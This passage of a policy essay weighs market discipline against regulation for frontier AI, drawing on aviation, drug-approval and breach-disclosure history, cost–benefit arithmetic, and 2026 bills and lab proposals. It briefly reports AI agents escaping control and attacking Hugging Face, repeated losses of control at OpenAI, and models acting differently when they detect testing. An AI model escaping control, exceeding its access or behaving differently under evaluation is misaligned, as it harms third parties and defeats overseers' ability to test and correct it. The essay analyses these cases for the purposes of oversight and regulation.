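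These studies also depend on disclosure rules. California's law requiring companies to tell people about breaches took effect in 2003, and other states copied it. Before then, many companies could keep breaches quiet, so investors couldn't react to them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that the disclosure laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Disclosure alone therefore seems to help, but not enough to replace security rules.

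### What stricter drug approval cost

The best-known evidence against strict approval comes from Peltzman's 1973 study of American drug regulation. From 1938, drug companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration more control over testing and also required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

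The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman estimated how many would have appeared without the new law and concluded that the law caused most of the fall. He then used sales data to compare what patients lost from missing drugs with what they saved by not buying useless ones. He thought patients had wasted little on useless drugs, partly because doctors soon stopped prescribing them. He estimated that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

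Critics attacked both sides of this calculation. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) questioned whether sales could measure a drug's benefit in the way Peltzman assumed. A government-commissioned review after 1962 found over 1,000 of about 3,400 older products ineffective, although doctors had kept prescribing many of them. In the terms used earlier for AI safety, a drug's effectiveness is often a credence good, because a patient who recovers can't tell whether the drug was the reason.

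Other countries also produced fewer new drugs in the 1960s, so the law can't explain the whole decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, which supports Peltzman's claim that the law discouraged innovation.

Peltzman also compared two levels of regulation. Under the old law, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had already kept thalidomide off the American market by refusing to approve it without better evidence. His study is therefore a good warning about adding requirements to a system that already checks safety, but weak evidence for having no checks. It is still relevant to AI because people rarely notice this kind of harm. A patient who dies because nobody developed the drug they needed has no company to sue, just as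 a tenant can't complain about the absence of a chatbot that a rule kept off the market.

### When market discipline worked

Market discipline seems to have worked best when companies got frequent feedback, buyers could identify the responsible seller, customers bore most of the loss, and safety rules stayed in the background. The table applies these conditions to each industry and separates everyday AI errors from rare disasters.

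| | Frequent feedback | Responsible seller known | Customers bear most of the loss | Background safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict |
| Investment banks | No, losses came together | Yes, but not their risks | No | Partly voluntary |
| Cars and drugs | For common defects | Usually | Mostly | Strict |
| Personal data | Only if somebody finds the breach | Often not | Often not | Mainly disclosure |
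| AI, everyday errors | Yes | Usually | Often | Few |
| AI, rare disasters | No | Uncertain | No | Few |

The ratings are judgments, and a handful of industries is too few to show which condition matters most. Airlines have all four, so their good record might be due to any of them. The commuter airlines are the best evidence that rules have an effect of their own.

Frontier AI differs most from aviation in how much feedback it gets on safety. An airline industry with 5 million departures a year and three accidents per million departures has about 15 accidents a year to learn from. AI labs make far fewer major releases than airlines make flights, and even a hundred safe releases in a row are weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low. Like banks before 2008, labs could collect a lot of data without learning about the risk that matters most.

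It is usually easy to tell which lab is responsible when a chatbot makes a mistake, but not always when an agent attacks a third party, as Hugging Face found. Victims of identity theft have the same problem, because they seldom know which company lost their personal data.

A business whose AI agent deletes its files is in roughly the position of an airline passenger, because the customer bears the loss. The targets of a cyberattack are more like the people whose data Equifax held, who couldn't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere.

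AI and the airlines also operate under different background rules. California and New York require large labs to report some incidents, a requirement closer to the breach-notification laws than to the FAA's rules on pilots and maintenance. Airlines achieved their safety record under inspection, so it is a weak reason for regulators to leave AI alone.

### Where the comparisons fail

AI looks safer than these industries in some ways. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user overnight, whereas a carmaker has to persuade millions of owners to bring their cars in for repair. Labs can keep records of what their models did, so they may find the cause of a failure faster than crash investigators. A lab can also test a model on thousands of simulated tasks without endangering anyone, which a drug company can't do with a new medicine.

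Other differences between AI and aviation make it look more dangerous to trust AI labs to keep themselves safe. A plane crash kills at most several hundred people, while a virus spread with a model's help could kill far more. Pilots are in danger along with their passengers, but a lab's staff usually aren't among the people its model harms. Once a lab has published a model's weights, it can't recall them.

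AI also changes faster than aircraft do. Airlines spent decades learning how jets fail, and the FAA wrote its rules partly in response to those failures. Labs replace their models every few months, so a good record with last year's models is weaker evidence about this year's. Thousands of companies may also depend on one model, so a fault in it could affect them all at once. In that respect, AI resembles the mortgage market of 2007 more than the airlines, though a faulty model doesn't necessarily spread losses from one company to the next as a failing bank can.

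The drug comparison has its own weakness, because no safety test for general-purpose models is as settled as a drug trial. A trial can usually measure whether patients get better, and regulators broadly agree on how to run one. Some AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Requiring approval for AI models today might therefore cause the delays that worried Peltzman without the protection that Kelsey provided.

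## What a regulator should show first and keep checking afterwards

A regulator deciding whether to rely on the market can make two mistakes. It can trust labs that turn out to be careless, or impose a rule on labs that would have been careful anyway. Europe made the first mistake with thalidomide, and Peltzman accused Congress of something like the second. The evidence a regulator needs depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

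### The cost of each mistake

Let q be the chance that the market prediction is wrong, and H the expected harm if it is wrong and there is no rule. A rule would prevent a share e of that harm and cost C, including the benefits people lose while a useful product is delayed.

If the regulator relies on the market and the prediction is wrong, society loses eH − C, the harm that the rule would have prevented minus the cost of the rule. If the regulator adopts a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, society loses C. Relying on the market is the better choice when

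q × (eH − C) < (1 − q) × C

which simplifies to

q < C / (eH)

The right-hand side is the break-even point, the highest chance of being wrong that the regulator can accept. For example, if a rule costs a tenth of the harm it would prevent, the regulator needs to be at least 90% confident that market incentives would prevent that harm without the rule.

In one hypothetical case, a regulator could require companies to test each update of a consumer chatbot on legal and medical questions. In another, a lab wants to sell a model that can break into well-defended networks, and the regulator could require that outside testers first try to defeat the model's safeguards. If the market gives this lab too little reason to be careful, there is a 10% chance that criminals will use the model to do $200 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $20 billion.

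| | Bad consumer advice, per year | Network break-ins, per release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the prediction is wrong (q) | 30% | 30% |
| Expected harm if it is wrong (H) | $400 million | $20 billion |
| Share of harm the rule prevents (e) | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of the rule (C) | $120 million | $500 million |
| Expected loss from wrongly relying on the market | $24 million | $2.85 billion |
| Expected loss from an unnecessary rule | $84 million | $350 million |
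| Break-even point | 60% | 5% |

The regulator should rely on the market for consumer advice but not for the hacking model, although it is equally confident in the market prediction in both cases.

The result for consumer advice could easily change. The rule would be worthwhile if the harm were more than twice as large or if the rule cost less than $60 million. The regulator can measure both the harm and the cost by surveying tenants, comparing chatbots' answers with the law, and asking companies what their tests cost.

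The result for the hacking model hardly depends on the cost of the rule, and would hold even if that cost were almost six times as high. It depends much more on the 10% chance of an attack. If that chance were below about 1.7%, the rule would cost more than it was worth, and experts could easily disagree about the chance by that much. A regulator who lets the lab go ahead may therefore be betting that a disaster is unlikely even if the lab is careless. The regulator should defend that claim separately from the market prediction.

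The tests also need to be good enough to prevent at least about 8% of the harm, or the rule for the hacking model would not be worth its cost.

### How much evidence to require

A reasonable standard would require stronger evidence when the harm is larger or harder to undo. It would also require stronger evidence when data is easier to get, because a regulator has little excuse for guessing what it could have measured.

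| | Data are easy to get | Data are hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is small or reversible | Collect the data before deciding | Explain the forecast and collect data as problems appear |
| Harm is large or irreversible | Show that the chance of error is below the break-even point | Allow only limited, reversible steps that produce data |

The hacking model falls in the bottom right cell, which is the difficult one. Nobody can fairly demand statistics on disasters that have never happened. But a lack of data doesn't make a disaster less likely, so it can't justify a full release. The regulator could instead let the lab sell the model to a few hundred companies that defend networks, and see what happens before deciding whether anyone else can buy it.

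Regulators shouldn't classify data as hard to get just because a lab holds it. An agency that could have asked for a lab's incident logs but didn't should have to meet the higher standard, much as the judges in Farmers Union and Lockyer expected FERC to check whether competition was working.

### The objection that rules are predictions too

Supporters of light regulation can reply that a rule also depends on predictions that the tests will find dangerous models, that officials will understand the results, and that the delay won't do more harm than the models. In the formula, e and C are as uncertain as q, and e can be negative, as in Laufer and colleagues' model of a weak rule that makes products less safe. On this view, regulators should meet the same burden of proof whichever choice they make.

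In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gives reasons to doubt AI licensing. He thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for a single licensing body, and that such a body would face political pressure from both the AI industry and its opponents. He concludes that licensing would concentrate too much power over AI.

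But Ball doesn't want to leave safety to the market either. He wrote after Anthropic announced Mythos, which he took as a sign that laissez-faire was unlikely to work. He proposes national transparency rules for the most serious risks, government tests for threats to national security, and a network of private organizations to check labs' claims about their safeguards. His plan would give a regulator much of the data it needs, but it leaves open what should happen to a lab whose claims turn out to be false.

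The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also accepts some regulation. Juan Londoño (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law will have to survive a possible veto from President Trump. He sees this as a chance to pass a light-touch law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

Supporters of regulation also make forecasts. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said in October that voluntary safeguards would not be enough because there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The race model supports his claim, but it is still a prediction about how labs will behave, and he should have to defend it with evidence.

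A government can also reduce the harm without controlling releases. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. If hospitals and banks repaired enough security flaws to cut the damage in the hacking example from $200 billion to $20 billion, the break-even point would rise from 5% to 50%, and relying on the market would become the better choice. However, defenders need time to make those repairs. Anthropic gave them some by limiting access to Mythos, but a regulator that wanted every lab to give defenders time might need a rule.

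### What waiting is worth

Rules do need evidence, but the objection doesn't account for how much easier some mistakes are to undo than others. A regulator can end an unnecessary delay next month, but nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them.

Suppose a lab plans to publish a model's weights. There is a 90% chance that the model is safe and brings $2 billion of benefits, and a 10% chance that it causes a net loss of $15 billion. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × $2 billion − 0.1 × $15 billion, or $300 million. If three months of tests would cost $200 million and reveal whether the model is dangerous, the lab could test first and publish only a safe model. The expected value would then be 0.9 × $2 billion − $200 million, or $1.6 billion.

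Economists call the difference an option value, because waiting keeps the option not to publish. This value depends heavily on whether a release can be reversed. If the lab kept the weights and could withdraw a dangerous model after a net loss of only $1 billion, an immediate release would be worth $1.7 billion, slightly more than waiting.

Even imperfect tests can justify a delay. If they never flag a safe model as dangerous, waiting is worthwhile as long as they catch more than about 13% of dangerous ones. But if the regulator learns nothing from them, the delay wastes $200 million. A regulator that wants to delay a release should therefore explain what it expects to learn.

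Rules can also be hard to undo. The FCC kept its licensing policy for 28 years without gathering evidence that it worked, and patients who die waiting for a drug don't benefit when Congress later relaxes the law. The choice that is harder to reverse should therefore require the strongest evidence. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is usually harder to reverse, but a permanent licensing system for every AI company would also require strong evidence.

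### Six parts of a defensible decision

A regulator can make its reliance on the market easier to reverse by deciding in advance how it will notice and correct a mistake. It needs six things:

1. **A stated prediction.** The regulator says what the market will achieve and by when, precisely enough for events to prove it wrong.
2. **Baseline data.** It records how labs behave now, so that it can tell later whether they have improved.
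3. **A monitor.** Someone regularly checks whether the market is producing the predicted safety.
4. **Reopening conditions.** The regulator lists the events or measurements that will oblige it to reconsider.
5. **An expiry date.** Its reliance ends on that date unless it renews the decision with new evidence, so critics don't have to petition for a change.
6. **Power to act.** The regulator can limit or stop the activity while it reconsiders.

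The White House accord of September 2026 provides part of this. At a meeting on December 3, its six signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by January 31, 2027. The auditors could become useful monitors, but an unfavorable audit would not oblige a company to do anything.

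The administration has used other powers. Its June 2 order said that the relevant section did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models, and ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "a de facto licensing regime". A government that improvises like this can stop a dangerous release, but labs don't know beforehand what will make it step in, and the public can't check whether it acts consistently.

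### A draft for one frontier release

Suppose the regulator lets the lab with the hacking model sell access to a limited group of customers without prior approval. The regulator might publish the following terms, although it would need evidence to choose the numbers.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Stated prediction | For six months, fear of lawsuits and lost customers will lead the lab to fix any working way around its safeguards within seven days. Nobody will use the model to do more than $10 million of damage. |
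| Baseline data | For the lab's last two models: how long such fixes took, how many incidents staff found, and what share of model activity they monitored |
| Monitor | Outside experts with a legal right to see the logs attack the safeguards every month. The lab reports incidents and near misses within 72 hours, including those with unreleased models. |
| Reopening conditions | A fix takes more than seven days; damage exceeds $10 million; the lab monitors a smaller share of activity; it relaxes a safeguard because a rival did; or a model still has unauthorized access to an outside network 72 hours after staff notice |
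| Expiry date | Six months after release, or when the lab releases a more capable model, if that is sooner |
| Power to act | The regulator can restrict sales or internal tests within 24 hours, for up to 45 days, while it reviews the case |

These terms might have helped prevent the attack on Hugging Face. They would have applied because they cover unreleased models as well as those on sale. If the OpenAI staff who noticed agents on the internet in May had reported it, the last reopening condition would probably have forced a review weeks before the break-in.

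The condition allows 72 hours because minor incidents are common. A regulator that reopened its whole decision after each of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control would have had little time for other work. A reopening condition also requires the regulator only to reconsider its decision, and the regulator might conclude that the lab had already solved the problem.

The list includes the share of activity that the lab monitors because a lab can reduce its incident count by looking less carefully. Outside experts also need to attack the safeguards, because reading a random sample of conversations would reveal little about rare misuse. If they read 10,000 conversations and found nothing dangerous, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of all conversations were dangerous. But a service with a billion conversations a month could still have about 300,000 dangerous ones.

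Under these terms, the lab still chooses its safeguards and its release date. But even this form of reliance on the market requires a law that gives the regulator access to the logs and the power to intervene.

### Private regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed using the market to improve regulation. The government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. It would license private regulators that could show they achieved this outcome, and require companies to buy services from one of them. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, perhaps by using AI to sample a bank's transactions automatically.

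This differs from the market prediction because the government, rather than customers, decides how much safety is enough, and the market finds ways to achieve it. The plan should work best where the government can measure outcomes, as it could with chatbots' advice to tenants. The government would have much more trouble deciding which private regulator was best at preventing a disaster that has never happened.

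Private regulators also need a reason to look hard for problems. A company might choose the most lenient regulator, much as banks once paid rating firms that gave top marks to bad mortgage securities. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how the government should pay private regulators. In its model, each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see this decision and then choose whether to take precautions.

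Suppose good tests cost a regulator $1 million for each company, and companies take precautions only if they see that the tests are good. The government might offer the regulator $2 million for every unsafe company it catches, which Bova and colleagues call a bounty incentive. But a regulator with good tests catches nobody, because the companies take precautions, so it loses $1 million per company. A regulator without good tests also catches nobody, but spends nothing. Regulators therefore stop paying for good tests, and companies stop taking precautions.

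Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every regulator except those it finds have missed unsafe behavior they should have caught. With a $2 million payment, a careful regulator now earns $1 million, and a lazy one earns nothing if the government finds out.

The incentive to be careful depends on how often the government discovers missed cases. If it discovers only 30% of them, a lazy regulator can expect $1.4 million and does better than a careful one. To make careful work more profitable, the government would have to discover more than half of the missed cases or raise the payment above about $3.3 million. Bova and colleagues accept that their plan requires a government that can monitor the AI market well, so private regulators can't replace public expertise.

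Their model also shows why the government has to require companies to use a regulator. Suppose a company that skips precautions develops AI 1.5 times as fast, the prize for being first is large, and regulators detect nothing. The payoffs then imply that companies tend to skip precautions unless the risk of a disaster is above about 78%, even though they would earn more as a group by taking precautions whenever the risk is above 33%. These figures count only the companies' own payoffs, so harm to other people would justify precautions at a lower risk. But the same system can overregulate when the risk is low and precautions take a long time.

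### A standards body or a federal gatekeeper

The heads of the three leading labs all want outsiders to test frontier models before the public gets them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. They disagree about who should have the final say.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Labs would at first submit their models for review voluntarily, but approval could later become a condition for selling a model. Until then, the plan would rely on customers and public opinion to make labs take part and act on the results. Starting this way would let the body gain experience before its mistakes could block a useful product. But the lab that most needs a review is the most likely to stay out, and a body that depends on the industry's money may hesitate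 to criticize it.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the FAA that could block model releases from the agency's first day. In his June 2026 proposal, he called for mandatory tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* quotes him as saying the government should be able to have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model doesn't meet high safety standards. Amodei leaves much less to the market than Hassabis does, at least at first, because a lab could not choose to release a model that failed.

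Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a US-led international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The body would certify companies and countries, and those that didn't comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

Any of these bodies could become a formality if it lacked skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to pass an assessment before release binds labs only as far as the responsible agency can keep up with the releases. That agency would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. The institute also notes that with only about five frontier labs, the government might be able to do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. This is a good argument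 against regulatory markets at the frontier, where so few customers could hardly support much competition among assessors.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

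The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to the labs. The July version, described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), would require large labs to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. Labs with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's benefits to outweigh the remaining risk.

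In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, or for 90 days after a formal finding. But the danger would have to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control that led to the Hugging Face attack, but the incident probably wouldn't have justified an emergency order.

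Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the independent verification model, likes the bill but wants the government to be able to make labs close gaps in their safeguards earlier. It also values the power to revoke the license of a verifier that does poor work. That power resembles a vigilant incentive, because a verifier that misses a danger could lose its future business. The July version of the bill would also have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

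Its ordinary penalties may be too small to change a release decision. A lab that broke the rules would pay up to $1 million per violation per day. If a lab gained $300 million by skipping tests, as in the earlier example, a single violation would have to last at least 300 days for the fines to cancel the gain.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have independent organizations do the checking. It comes closest to the licensing that Ball opposes, although Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

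The SAFE AI Act would leave the least to the market. Government evaluators would work inside the labs, with or without the labs' consent, and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would make it easier for a victim like Hugging Face to recover its losses. CAISI could also require labs to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep humans involved in AI research.

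Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the act's sponsors, wants to ensure that safety "never depends on a company's promise", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But apart from the secretary's emergency powers, most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. A lab that releases a model every nine or ten weeks would release about eight in that time.

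The table lists the designs roughly in order of how much they leave to the market, starting with the most. The row for the FRONTIER Act describes the July version.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | The same body | Nobody at first |
| FRONTIER Act | Labs, within federal minimum requirements | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce secretary, in an emergency |
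| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market | Government, by setting outcomes | Licensed private regulators | Depends on the powers the government grants |
| Amodei's proposal | Government | Outside testers and auditors | A federal agency |
| MONITOR Act | Government | Independent verifiers | The new regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government evaluators inside labs | Commerce secretary |

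None of the three proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September the original FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Representative Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan announced her revised version on November 19 but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah.

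The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. The bills' prospects should improve, because Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would have to win over dozens of Republicans.
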